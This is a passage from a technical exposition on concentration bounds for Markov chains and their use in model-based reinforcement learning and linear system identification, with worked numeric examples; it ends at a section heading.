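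An older technique cuts the run into blocks and treats alternate blocks as nearly independent. The analyst could divide her log into 20 blocks of 500 hours and use every second one. The chain then runs for 500 hours between the blocks she uses, which brings its distribution within 0.98⁵⁰⁰/2, or about 0.00002, of the stationary one. The ten block averages therefore behave like independent draws, except with a probability of about 0.0002, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to them. She can do the same with the other ten blocks and combine the results. Each block counts as one draw however long it is, so the blocks should be as short as the mixing allows.

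If the chain's dependence on its past decays exponentially, the block length only needs to grow with the logarithm of the run length. *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos) assumes exponential decay to learn a policy for a continuous state space from one trajectory. Its error bound shrinks like 1/N^(1/4) for N steps. The paper notes that with slower, polynomial decay, the bound would shrink only logarithmically in N.

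Paulin keeps all the blocks and instead bounds how far a change in one block can spread into later ones. With blocks of 35 hours, c is at most 9 × 35 = 315, which makes the log worth 32 draws.

*Matrix Concentration Inequalities for Time-Inhomogeneous Markov Chains* (Zanetti, 2026) gives a more recent bound that covers chains whose transition rule changes over time, as when a system's operator changes her policy. It assumes that each step reduces the distance between two copies of the chain by a fraction κ on average, whatever states they are in. The factor c grows like 1/κ, whereas in the minorisation bound it grows like 1/λ². At κ = 0.02, the bound's large constant cancels this advantage, and the log is equivalent to between two and three independent draws under this bound. For chains that mix much more slowly, Zanetti's bound is better than the minorisation bound.

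| Bound | Property it uses | Independent draws that 10,000 hours are worth | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | exact variance | 101 | 0.098 |
| León and Perron | spectral gap, reversible chain | 101 | 0.135 |
| Freedman | solution of the Poisson equation | 86 | 0.146 |
| Paulin | mixing time | 32 | 0.241 |
| Glynn and Ormoneit | minorisation | 4 | above 0.5 |
| Zanetti | contraction at each step | 2.6 | above 0.5 |
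| Moulos | hitting times | 1 | above 0.5 |

All the margins are for a run that starts from the stationary distribution. The estimated share cannot be off by more than 0.5, so the last three bounds provide no information about this log. They are still correct, and they are useful in proofs, where only the order of growth with n matters.

For continuous states, even minorisation is often too strong an assumption. A robot arm, for example, can reach only nearby positions in the next moment. *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (Chen, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) requires only that the averages of the functions under study converge, for instance those of all functions that vary smoothly with position. Some systems can be learned without any mixing, but proving this requires a different argument.

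### Estimating the whole transition matrix

To estimate every row of a transition matrix, an analyst needs accurate rows and enough visits to each state. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space*, give a bound with one term for each requirement. For a chain with d states, the L1 error of every row is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the length of the run is at least a constant times the larger of

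max(d, ln(1/(εδ))) / (ε²π⋆) and ln(dR/δ) / (γπ⋆).

Here π⋆ is the stationary probability of the rarest state and γ is the pseudo-spectral gap. R measures how far the starting distribution is from the stationary one and is at most 1/√π⋆.

The first expression comes from the accuracy requirement and does not depend on the mixing time. An L1 error of ε takes on the order of d/ε² records from each state, and the chain visits the rarest state only about once in 1/π⋆ steps. The second expression is the time after which every state has received roughly its expected share of visits, and it does not depend on ε. Slow mixing therefore adds to the number of steps needed for accuracy instead of multiplying it.

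For the weather chain with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the accuracy term is about 150,000 and the waiting term about 200, both before multiplying by the unspecified constant. If the weather changed with probability one in a million, the waiting term would be about two million, more than the accuracy term. Most runs shorter than that would contain too few visits to one of the two states.

The proof separates the two terms in the same way. When the estimate fails, either some state's visit count is outside half to one and a half times its expected value, or some row is wrong although its count is within that range. Wolfer and Kontorovich bound the probability of the first event using concentration inequalities with the pseudo-spectral gap. For the second, they use the pre-drawn lists, which they take from a 1961 article by Patrick Billingsley, and sum the probabilities over all counts in the range.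 An earlier version of their proof used martingales, and in most cases the accuracy term in its bound was larger by a factor of ln d.

Both terms are necessary in the worst case. Wolfer and Kontorovich show that for any estimation method, some chains require on the order of d/(ε²π⋆) steps and others require on the order of d ln d/γ. The chains in the first group have a state that is hard to reach and whose transition probabilities are hard to estimate. Those in the second group spend equal time in all states in the long run, so 1/π⋆ equals d.

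The result changes if the error is measured in how often each pair of successive states occurs. Wolfer and Kontorovich use this measure when there are infinitely many states, because the states' probabilities then have no positive lower bound. With this measure, the mixing time multiplies the entire bound, which for d states is about d²/ε² times the mixing time, up to logarithms. The frequency of a pair is an average over time, and in the weather log the frequency of two calm hours in a row is about as uncertain as the share of calm hours.

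### Estimating the mixing time from the same run

An analyst does not usually know the mixing time or the spectral gap, but can estimate them from the log. In a two-state chain, the gap is the sum of the two probabilities of leaving a state. Each estimated probability has a standard error of 0.0014, so the 95% interval for the gap is about 0.02 ± 0.004. The corresponding interval for its reciprocal, the relaxation time, is 42 to 63 hours, and the true value is 50. The analyst can therefore tell from the log that it is worth only about a hundred independent draws.

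Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path*, gave the first procedure that computes an interval for the mixing time of a reversible chain from a single run, with no other information about the chain. The width of the interval shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the run length. Estimating the gap within a constant factor takes about 1/(γπ⋆) steps up to logarithms, where γ is now the gap itself. This is the same order as the waiting term for the transition matrix.

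In non-reversible chains, the second eigenvalue can be misleading about how fast the chain mixes. *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (2019) estimates the pseudo-spectral gap instead. According to *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (2024), this takes no more data than in the reversible case, up to logarithmic factors. *Empirical and Instance-Dependent Estimation of Markov Chain and Mixing Time* (2019) avoids eigenvalues by measuring how much the chain brings different starting distributions together, and reports much narrower confidence intervals.

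No procedure can recover a mixing time from a log in which the state never changes. If the weather changed each hour with probability one in a million, about 99% of 10,000-hour logs would contain only one kind of weather. Such a log would have no data on transitions from the other state, and any valid confidence interval for the mixing time would have to include extremely long times.

### Actions that depend on the whole past

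The weather chain involves no decisions, but in a log of an operated system, a logging policy chose the actions. If the policy picks each action with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state, the state-action pairs form a Markov chain, and the results for chains apply to them. But an operator's choices may also depend on earlier events. If two breakdowns last winter still make her service the pump more often, the pairs are not a Markov chain, and the definitions of mixing time and spectral gap no longer apply.

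It is also not enough for the system to mix fast under each action separately. Banerjee, Honnappa and Rao (2022), in *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains*, give an example with three states and three actions. Action 1 always takes state 1 to state 2, action 2 takes state 2 to state 3, and action 3 takes state 3 to state 1. For every other state-action pair, the next state is uniformly random. Repeating any one action gives an ergodic chain. But a policy that starts in state 1 and cycles through actions 1, 2 and 3 also cycles through states 1, 2 and 3, so its log contains at most three of the nine state-action pairs.

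Banerjee and colleagues therefore make assumptions about the log as a whole. They assume that after any visit to a state-action pair, whatever the history, the expected number of steps until the next visit is below some number T. The expected number of visits to each pair in m steps is then more than m/T − 1. With d states and k actions, T must be larger than dk/2. They also make a technical assumption that rules out processes that become deterministic at some step.

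The remaining assumption concerns memory. The mixing coefficient for steps i and j is the largest change, in total variation distance, that a different state and action at step i can cause in the distribution of everything from step j onwards, given the same earlier history. The weaker version of the assumption requires 1 plus the sum of these coefficients over all later steps j to stay below a constant C for every i. The stronger version requires the coefficients to shrink geometrically as j − i grows. For the weather chain the coefficients are 0.98, 0.98², and so on, and C is 50. An operator who switches permanently to daily servicing after the first breakdown violates both versions, because that breakdown affects all her later actions.

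Banerjee and colleagues state in their summary that, under geometric mixing, on the order of d²k samples are enough to learn all the transition matrices, and that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Under the weaker assumption, their bound is about d²k². Like Wolfer and Kontorovich's bound, theirs has one term for accuracy and one for visits, and the two summary figures come from different terms.

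The accuracy term should be about dT/ε², because every pair needs on the order of d/ε² records and may supply only one every T steps. If pairs are visited about equally often, T is about dk, which gives d²k/ε². The printed theorems omit a factor from this term. The theorem for geometric mixing has d/ε² instead of dT/ε². With one action and 100 equally common states, d/ε² steps would give only about 1/ε² records per state, but each row needs about 100/ε². The mistake seems to come from an earlier proposition, which bounds the error of a row when its visit count lies between a low and a high value. It uses the high value where only the low one is safe. Correcting this makes the accuracy term agree with the summary.

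The visits term depends on which concentration inequality is available. The log must be long enough that a pair with m/T expected visits rarely gets fewer than half of them. Under the weaker assumption, Banerjee and colleagues use a Hoeffding-type inequality, which allows for all m steps changing the count. The chance of a shortfall is then about exp(−m/(C²T²)), up to a constant in the exponent, so m must be of order C²T², or d²k² if C is a constant. Geometric mixing permits a Bernstein-type inequality, which accounts for the fact that a rare pair's count changes in few steps. The exponent is then of order m/(CT), up to logarithms, as long as no pair is visited much more often than once every T steps.

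For 20 states, 5 actions, T = 100 and ε = 0.1, the accuracy term is 200,000 and the visits term under weaker mixing is 10,000 × C², ignoring constants. The visits term is therefore larger only when C exceeds about 4.5. With the weather chain's C of 50, it would be 25 million.

These guarantees help someone decide in advance how long to log. An analyst with a finished log can count the visits to each state-action pair and use the confidence intervals from the pre-drawn lists that hold at every visit count. Those intervals are valid for any logging policy, however long its memory, so she can bound the error in an estimated row without assuming anything about mixing. Mixing assumptions matter again if she wants to know before logging that no pair will end up with only three records.

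Banerjee, Rao and Honnappa (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation of the Transition Density of Controlled Markov Chains*, use the same distinction for continuous states and actions. They estimate the transition probabilities with a histogram and use the data to choose its cells. Their error bound holds for any logging policy, without conditions on return times or mixing, because it averages the error over the state-action pairs in the log. The estimate can still be arbitrarily bad for pairs that are not in the log. When they measure the error in a way that does not depend on the log, they need assumptions on return times and mixing.

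A policy that varies its actions can also produce a better log than a fixed one. Suppose that state x is hard to reach under action 1 and easy to reach under action 2, and the reverse is true for state y. Logging each action separately then takes a long time to collect records of x under action 1. If the actions alternate, action 2 brings the system to x, where action 1 is taken next. Banerjee and colleagues prove, under some conditions, that one alternating run needs less than half the data of two separate runs. In their simulation of a shop's inventory under a low and a high price, the alternating log also did better when the target error was small.

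### When a central limit theorem exists

For long logs, the normal approximation gives narrower margins than any of the inequalities. The central limit theorem of Su and colleagues justifies it for logging policies with memory, under the return-time condition and the weaker mixing assumption. In the limit, errors scaled by the square root of the visit count have variances p(1 − p) and covariances −pp′ within a row, as for independent draws, and errors for different pairs are independent. The logging policy does not appear in these formulas. For the weather log, the approximation gives a margin of 0.0028 around the estimated probability of a change.

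The proof uses mixing only to ensure that the ratio of each visit count to its expected value tends to 1. Su and colleagues can then replace the random count with a fixed number of entries from the pre-drawn list, for which the classical theorem holds, and show that the difference vanishes. Their theorem also gives a chi-square test of whether a log agrees with a proposed transition matrix.

If the expected wait after the i-th visit grows like i^α, which the theorem covers for α below 1, a log of n steps still contains at least on the order of n^(1/(1+α)) visits. Suppose that on the i-th occasion when an operator could run a worn pump for a day, she does so with probability 1/i^(1/3). After a million occasions she has about 15,000 records. The waits grow like the square root of the number of records, so α is 1/2, which the theorem covers.

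If the probability is 1/i² from the second occasion on, the expected number of records is 0.64 over unlimited time, and half of all logs contain none. Su and colleagues' proof that no estimator can have a central limit theorem then applies, as in the three-state chain. The reason here is that logs without a record are the same under any two possible distributions for what a worn pump does next. For at least one of the two, any estimator is therefore off by at least half the distance between them in at least a quarter of all logs. More logging does not change this, so the error multiplied by any factor that grows without limit has no limiting distribution.

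A probability such as 1/i lies between these cases. The number of records then grows without limit, but only logarithmically with the number of occasions, and a million occasions yield about 13 records. Neither theorem covers this case. Su and colleagues call the region between the two results a "grey area" and leave it open.

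## A value function computed from the same data as the model

Every failure so far came from how an agent collects or groups its records. The next one can occur even when a simulator supplies all the records independently, because it comes from using the same records to estimate the model and then to compute the value function.

A planner needs averages over the rows of the model more than the rows themselves. The value V(s) of a state is the expected total discounted reward from s onwards, and the best possible values satisfy the Bellman equation

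V(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a)·V(s')],

where r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. If the planner uses p̂ in place of p, its error at (s,a) is γ times

(p̂ − p)·V = Σ (p̂(s'|s,a) − p(s'|s,a))·V(s').

If V is fixed before sampling, the error in the estimated mean of V(s') is the error of an ordinary average. Each sampled successor contributes one number, V(s'), and Hoeffding's inequality applies regardless of the number of possible successor states. But a planner computes V from the empirical model, so V depends on the same counts as p̂.

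### How large the error can be

In one example, a state-action pair has 100 equally likely successors and 1000 independent samples, and V takes values between 0 and 1. If V is fixed in advance, the estimate of its expected value has a standard error of at most 0.5/√1000, or 0.016, and Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.01 is 0.051. If V is instead chosen from the counts, with value 1 for every successor that appears more than the expected ten times and 0 for the rest, the overestimates add up and no underestimate offsets them. The error then equals half the L1 distance between p̂ and p, which averages about 0.125. For a V fixed in advance, the probability of an error that large is below 10⁻¹³ by Hoeffding's inequality.

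The counts at (s,a) influence V indirectly, even though a sensible planner does not choose V to maximise its error. They change the estimated value of s, which changes the values of states that lead to s, and some of those may be successors of (s,a). Consider a machine that earns 1 for each day it starts in working order, survives each day with probability p = 0.99, and earns nothing after it breaks down. With γ = 0.99, a working machine is worth 1/(1 − γp), or about 50.3. After 1000 simulated days, the planner estimates this value as V = 1/(1 − γp̂). This estimate is too high when p̂ is too high, so the error (p̂ − p)·V has a mean of about 0.025 instead of zero. This bias is small compared with the standard error of 0.158.

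It is hard to prove that the effect stays small in general. For a policy chosen before sampling, Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by writing the error in the policy's estimated value as a discounted sum of terms (p̂ − p)·V, where V is the policy's true value function and therefore does not depend on the data. But a planner chooses its policy from the data, so even the true value function of that policy depends on the counts.

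### Covering every value function at once

The L1 distance gives an error bound that holds for every V. For V between 0 and 1, the error is at most half the L1 distance, which Weissman's bound limits to 0.192 in the example. The agent would need about 14,000 samples instead of 1000 to reduce this limit to 0.051. When there are many successors, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of successors. With 1000 equally likely successors and 1000 samples, the L1 distance averages 0.74, although the standard error for a fixed V is still at most 0.016.

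R-MAX, the original MBIE and UCRL2 all rely on L1 bounds, so their guarantees hold for any V the planner computes, but these bounds require extra samples. In problems with episodes of H steps, Chen and colleagues state that UCRL2's regret bound is at least √(H²S) times the best possible, a factor of about 45 for 20 states and 10 steps.

A second way is to list M value functions before sampling, apply Hoeffding's inequality to each with a share δ/M of the failure probability, and round the computed V to the nearest function on the list. The margin is √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)) plus the rounding error. If each of the 100 successors can take 50 different values, M is 50¹⁰⁰ and the margin is about 0.465, more than twice the L1 margin. The L1 margin is smaller because the L1 bound is a union bound over only the 2¹⁰⁰ functions whose values are all 0 or 1. These are enough because the error is linear in V,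 so it is largest at one of them.

A grid is worthwhile when the data can change V in only a few ways. If V depends on the data only through a single number, a grid of a thousand functions is enough.

### Bernstein's and Freedman's inequalities

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of V, which is wasteful when V rarely varies. Let V be 1 if the pump works the next morning and 0 if it has broken down, which happens with probability 0.02. The variance is 0.0196, against a maximum of 0.25 for values between 0 and 1. Bernstein's inequality takes this into account. In the version of Chen and colleagues, a fixed V with values between 0 and b satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

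|(p̂ − p)·V| ≤ √(2 ln(4/δ)·Var(V)/n) + 2b ln(4/δ)/(3n),

where Var(V) is the variance of V(s') when s' comes from p. For the pump, with n = 1000 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.019 instead of 0.051. The agent does not know p and so cannot compute this variance. An empirical version of the inequality uses the variance under p̂ and has a larger second term. Its margin here is about 0.029.

Freedman's inequality does for martingales what Bernstein's does for independent samples. Let Z₁, Z₂, … be a martingale difference sequence with no term above b. Write Sₙ for the sum of the first n terms and Wₙ for the sum of their variances, each taken given the history before the term. Hoeffding's lemma bounded E[exp(λZ)] using the range of Z. A bound that uses the variance is

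E[exp(λZ)] ≤ exp(g·Var(Z)), with g = (e^(λb) − 1 − λb)/b².

The process exp(λSₙ − gWₙ) therefore starts at 1 and does not grow on average, so Ville's inequality applies to it. A suitable choice of λ gives, for any x > 0 and v > 0,

P(Sₙ ≥ x and Wₙ ≤ v for some n) ≤ exp(−x²/(2v + 2bx/3)).

For independent samples, Wₙ is n times the variance, which leads back to Bernstein's inequality.

Variance matters for planning because errors add up along a path. Take an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and let Vₕ be the value of a policy from step h on. The values lie between 0 and H, so the variance of the next state's value could be of order H² at any one step, and one might expect the H steps together to give H³. But the terms

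Vₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) − Vₕ(sₕ) + rₕ

form a martingale difference sequence. When we add them over an episode, all the values cancel except the first, which leaves the total reward minus V₁(s₁). Martingale differences are uncorrelated, so the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H²/4. The value can vary a great deal at some steps, but not at all of them.

In the discounted setting, the same argument reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues first bound the variance at every step by its largest possible value, and find that about 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples per state are enough to estimate a policy's value within ε. When they add the variances along the path instead, they need only about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²).

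### Applying the bound only to the optimal value function

Bernstein's inequality still requires a V that does not depend on the counts. One such function always exists, namely the optimal value function V* of the true MDP. The agent does not know it, but a proof can use it. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) does so for UCB-VI, an algorithm for problems that restart after every H steps. Before each episode, UCB-VI plans in the empirical model with a bonus for uncertainty added to every reward. The proof splits the error into

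(p̂ − p)·V = (p̂ − p)·V* + (p̂ − p)·(V − V*).

Bernstein's inequality covers the first term. The second term needs a bound that holds for every possible V, which includes the extra factor for the number of successors, but this bound shrinks as V approaches V*. In the example with 100 successors, the two margins add up to about 0.074 if V exceeds V* by at most 0.1, and to 0.151 if V can exceed V* by up to 0.5.

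The same fixed function, V*, is enough to show that the bonus keeps the planned value V from falling below V*. The proof works backwards from the last step. If V is at least V* at step h + 1, then p̂·V is at least p̂·V*. Since p̂·V* plus a Hoeffding bonus is at least p·V*, V is at least V* at step h too. A bonus based on the variance of V needs more care, because raising some values can lower the variance and therefore the bonus. Chen and colleagues choose the constants so that p̂·V plus the bonus never falls when a value rises.

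Over K episodes, and up to logarithmic factors, the regret of UCB-VI is at most

√(SAH³K) + S²AH³.

The first term is the best possible. The second comes from the gap between V and V*, and it is negligible only when K is well above S³AH³, which is 40 million episodes for 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps. It is unclear whether UCB-VI learns slowly before that point or the bound is loose, since there is no lower bound for this algorithm.

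### Leaving out one state

With a simulator, one can avoid the extra factor S. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) introduced an argument for this that works on one state at a time.

Fix a state s, and let V̂ be the optimal value function of the empirical model. Change the model so that every action in s leads back to s and gives reward (1 − γ)u, for a number u that we choose. The value of s in the changed model is u, because u = (1 − γ)u + γu. If we choose u = V̂(s), then V̂ satisfies the changed model's Bellman equation at s by the choice of u, and at every other state because nothing there has changed. The equation has only one solution, so V̂ is also the optimal value function of the changed model.

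The changed model contains no data from s, so for any u fixed in advance, its value function is independent of p̂(·|s,a) for every action a. Hoeffding's or Bernstein's inequality therefore applies to that value function. The data collected at s influence V̂ only through the single number V̂(s).

Since nobody knows this number in advance, the proof lists possible values of u. Changing u by some amount changes every value in the model by at most that amount, so a finely spaced list adds little error. If rewards are scaled so that all values lie between 0 and 1, a list of 1001 evenly spaced values of u gives a margin of 0.079 for 1000 samples, including the rounding error. The margin is 0.051 for a fixed V and 0.192 from the L1 bound. With probability 0.99, the error for the planner's own V̂ is therefore at most 0.079, well below the 0.125 that a hand-picked V produces.

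An analysis from 2013 showed that planning in the empirical model is as sample-efficient as any method can be, but only with a total of at least about S²A/(1 − γ)² samples. The 2019 argument lowered this threshold to SA/(1 − γ)². *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lowered it again, to SA/(1 − γ), below which no method can do much better than guess. For 1000 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99, the three thresholds are 10¹¹, 10⁸ and 10⁶, ignoring constants. With 10⁶ samples, each state-action pair gets 100 samples but may have 1000 successors, so most of its estimated transition probabilities would be zero. The plan can still be as good as the data allow, even with such a poor model.

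The 2020 proof adds small random amounts to the rewards before planning. Chen and colleagues give a proof without this step and credit Zurek and Chen (2025) with showing that it is unnecessary. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Parameterized MDPs with a Generative Model* (2021) adapts the argument to problems with a linear transition model.

### Splitting the data

The most direct remedy is to compute V from some of the samples and p̂ from the others. For one average, the loss of precision is small, and the margin is 0.073 with 500 samples for each purpose. But planners usually work by value iteration, which starts from V = 0 and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Each sweep produces a new V, so the next sweep needs fresh samples. For γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, it takes about 460 sweeps to get within 1 of the solution, so a thousand samples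 per state-action pair would leave about two for each sweep.

In a log, the visit counts also link V to the outcomes. An analyst with many independent episodes can remove this link by splitting the episodes into two halves. She counts the visits to each state-action pair in the first half and keeps the first m records of that pair from the second half, where m is a little below the count. These records are the first m entries of the pair's pre-drawn list, and m does not depend on the entries. The records are therefore equivalent to simulator output, unless the second half has fewer than m records for some pair.

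If each episode visits a pair at most once and each half contains about 1000 visits, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of at most about 45. Setting m to 150 below the count is therefore nearly always safe. She then keeps about 850 of 2000 records, so her margins are about 1.5 times as wide as if she had used them all. She can split one long trajectory the same way, but she needs a larger allowance if the chain mixes slowly, because the visit counts then vary more, as they did in the weather log.

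### Which part of the problem comes from the single run

The two kinds of dependence can be told apart in problems with H steps and separate transition probabilities for each step. The planner works backwards, so it computes Vₕ₊₁ only from records of step h + 1 and later. With a simulator, these are independent of the records of step h, so Bernstein's inequality applies directly even though the planner uses every sample. Chen and colleagues therefore need no leave-one-out argument. So reusing data causes dependence only where the process can return to the same row of the model, as it can in the discounted problem.

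The random visit count in a single run is a separate problem, which arises even when V is fixed. A union bound over the possible counts handles it, with the same small loss in tightness as for a single probability.

When an agent computes V from its own run in the problem with H steps, Vₕ₊₁ depends on the outcomes at step h. Those outcomes determine which states the agent visits next, and so how many records of each state at step h + 1 the planner has for computing Vₕ₊₁. The leave-one-out argument does not remove this dependence, because deleting the records of one state does not undo their effect on the other states' counts.

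If all the counts were fixed, Vₕ₊₁ would again be independent of the outcomes at step h, so one could prove a bound for every possible history of the counts and add up the failure probabilities. This fails for UCB-VI because there are too many histories. Over a million episodes, a single state-action pair at a single step has 2^1,000,000 possible histories, since each episode may or may not visit it.

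MVP (monotonic value propagation) is a variant of UCB-VI that updates the estimate for a pair only when its visit count reaches a power of two. This happens in at most 20 of a million episodes, and only those episodes matter, so the number of histories falls to less than 10¹⁰². Its logarithm is small enough that the union bound adds only logarithmic factors to the regret. The proof uses the pre-drawn samples construction, in which K successors are drawn in advance for every pair and step. The drawback of MVP is that it ignores some of its data. After 1000 visits to a pair, it uses only records 257 to 512.

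### Rates and lower bounds

The table lists Chen and colleagues' rates, without constants and logarithmic factors. For a simulator or logged data, the rate is the total number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of the best. For online learning, it is the regret after K episodes.

| Data | Method | Rate | Matches the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, discounted | Plan in the empirical model | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | For every ε |
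| Simulator, H steps | Plan in the empirical model | SAH⁴/ε² | For every ε |
| Online, H steps | UCB-VI | √(SAH³K) + S²AH³ | Once K exceeds about S³AH³ |
| Online, H steps | MVP | √(SAH³K), or HK if smaller | For every K |
| Log, discounted | VI-LCB | SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²) | For every ε |

VI-LCB is value iteration with a penalty for uncertainty instead of a bonus, so it avoids actions that seldom appear in the log. C* is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between how often the optimal policy would visit the pair and how often the pair appears in the log. If the log comes from a near-expert, C* is close to 1, and VI-LCB needs about A times fewer samples than a planner that queries a simulator for every pair. The requirement on it is also weaker, since it has to do well only on average over the starting states.

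VI-LCB uses the whole log in every sweep, and the leave-one-out argument handles the resulting dependence between the value function and the data. Earlier analyses assumed fresh samples for each sweep and needed more data. The theorem assumes that the records are independent draws of state-action pairs with their successors, so it covers the reuse of data across sweeps but not the effects of sampling from a single trajectory. Chen and colleagues note that results of this kind often extend to one Markovian trajectory.

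The machine that breaks down shows where the factor (1 − γ)³ comes from. Suppose it survives each day with probability either 0.99 or 0.9908. Its value is then 50.3 or 52.3, and anyone who can estimate the value within 1 can nearly always tell the two cases apart. It takes about 15,000 samples for the standard error of the estimated survival probability to fall to 0.0008, the gap between the two probabilities. In general, if the chance of a breakdown is of order 1 − γ, a difference of ε in value corresponds to a difference of order (1 − γ)²ε in probability. The variance of one sample is of order 1 − γ, so it takes about (1 − γ)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) = 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples to detect the difference.

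This lower bound holds for independent samples and any method of analysing them, so using fresh data for every calculation would not improve the rate that planners reach by reusing their data. Learning online does not worsen the rate either. MVP finds a policy within ε of the best after about SAH⁴/ε² steps, the same number as with a simulator, although its guarantee covers only the states in which episodes start. Both MVP and this comparison require separate transition probabilities for each step and a restart after every H steps. For online learning in discounted problems, or with the same transition probabilities at every step, it is still unknown whether any algorithm can reach the best rate from the first episode.

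## A continuous system that never visits the same state twice

Every estimate so far has relied on repeated visits. When the state is a real number, such as the temperature of a chemical reactor, no value recurs exactly, so every visit count is 0 or 1 and the empirical model is useless. The agent has to assume a formula that connects different states and fit the formula's parameters to the run, which engineers call system identification.

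The simplest formula is linear. Let x_t be the deviation of the reactor's temperature from its target after t minutes, and suppose that

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + η_t,

where the disturbances η_t are independent with mean zero. If a = 0.9, a tenth of any deviation disappears each minute. If a = 1, the deviation is a random walk, and if a is above 1, the reactor runs away. In the numerical examples, the noise is normal with standard deviation 1 and the run starts at x₀ = 0.

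### The error of least squares

The least-squares estimate of a minimises the sum of squared prediction errors (x_{t+1} − a·x_t)² over the run. It is

â = Σ x_t·x_{t+1} / Σ x_t².

If we substitute a·x_t + η_t for x_{t+1}, the first part of the numerator cancels against the denominator, and the error is

â − a = Σ x_t·η_t / Σ x_t².

This is a weighted sum of the noise terms, where η_t has weight x_t divided by the sum of squares. Hoeffding's proof would need only small changes if the weights were fixed in advance, but here each x_t depends on earlier noise, and the sum of squares includes later states that depend on η_t, so the weight of a noise term depends on that term itself. The weights also have no upper limit. After two steps, the only informative transition is from x₁ to x₂, and the error is η₁/η₀. This ratio exceeds 1 in absolute value half the time, and it has no mean because η₀ can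 be arbitrarily close to zero.

The numerator alone is a sum of martingale differences x_t·η_t, because given the history up to time t, x_t is known and η_t has mean zero. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality does not apply, because it requires each term to lie in an interval of fixed length, and the spread of x_t·η_t is proportional to |x_t|. One could cap the states at a value they rarely exceed, say 3.5 standard deviations, but the margin would be 3.5 times as wide as the typical size of the states warrants.

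### The self-normalised bound

A better approach is to compare the numerator with the sum of squares that this particular run produced. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved a bound of this kind with a mixture argument like the one for the KL divergence. They assume that the noise is sub-Gaussian, which means that for some R and every λ

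E[exp(λη_t) | history] ≤ exp(λ²R²/2).

Normal noise satisfies this with R equal to its standard deviation. By Hoeffding's lemma, noise confined to an interval of width w satisfies it with R = w/2.

Take R = 1, and write S_t for the numerator and V_t for the sum of squares up to time t. For any fixed λ, the process

M_t(λ) = exp(λS_t − λ²V_t/2)

starts at 1 and does not grow on average, because x_t is known before η_t arrives and the second term in the exponent offsets the expected growth of the first. The random size of the states causes no difficulty, since V_t keeps track of it. The best choice, λ = S_t/V_t, is unknown in advance, so the proof averages M_t(λ) over a normal distribution for λ with mean 0 and variance 1/v. The integral has a closed form:

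M_t = √(v/(v + V_t)) · exp(S_t²/(2(v + V_t))).

Applying Ville's inequality as before and restoring R gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all t at once,

|S_t| ≤ R√((v + V_t)(ln((v + V_t)/v) + 2 ln(1/δ))).

Dividing by V_t gives a margin for â that the analyst can compute from the observed states and R, with no assumption about a. For 1000 steps with a = 0.9, the sum of squares is typically about 5260, and with v = 1 the 95% margin is 0.053. The normal approximation gives 0.027, but that margin is valid only for a run length fixed beforehand.

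Visit counts are the special case in which x_t is 1 when the agent visits a given state-action pair and 0 otherwise. V_t is then the visit count, and S_t is the sum of the errors at the visits. For one transition probability after 1000 visits, with R = 1/2, v = 1 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.064, compared with 0.051 for a sample size fixed in advance and 0.085 from the union bound over 10,000 steps.

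With several state variables, determinants of matrices replace v and v + V_t. Many analyses apply the bound to each variable separately and then add the failure probabilities. *Finite-sample bounds for multi-output system identification* (2026) treats all variables together and obtains tighter bounds.

### Why slow mixing helps

A run with a = 0.9 forgets its past more slowly than one with a = 0, yet it gives the more accurate estimate. Once the chain has settled, the variance of x_t is 1/(1 − a²), so the sum of squares is about T/(1 − a²) after T steps. The variance of the numerator has the same size, because martingale differences are uncorrelated. The standard error of â is therefore about

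√(T/(1 − a²)) / (T/(1 − a²)) = √((1 − a²)/T).

*CLT-Optimal Parameter Error Bounds for Linear System Identification* (Zhou and Tu, 2026) gives this limit for any number of state variables. For 1000 steps, the standard error is 0.032 at a = 0 and 0.014 at a = 0.9.

An analysis by effective sample size predicts the opposite, that the error should grow as a approaches 1, because it divides the number of steps by the mixing time, which is proportional to 1/(1 − a). *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) uses the resulting rate as its benchmark for "learning with mixing", and calls a rate "learning without mixing" if its constant is far below the mixing time. In one dimension and without constants, the benchmark is √(1/((1 − a)T)).

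| a | Standard error of â after 1000 steps | Benchmark with mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.014 | 0.100 |
| 0.99 | 0.0045 | 0.316 |

The benchmark is wrong because the noise at each step is new however slowly the chain mixes, and slow mixing makes the states larger. The fraction that survives a minute is easier to estimate from a deviation of 5 degrees than from one of half a degree, because the disturbance is about 1 degree in both cases. The effective sample size still matters for the long-run average temperature, as it did for the share of calm hours in the weather log. The standard error of that average after 1000 steps is 0.032 at a = 0 and 0.32 at a = 0.9, so the slower reactor's average is harder to estimate even though its dynamics are easier to estimate.

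### The small-ball condition

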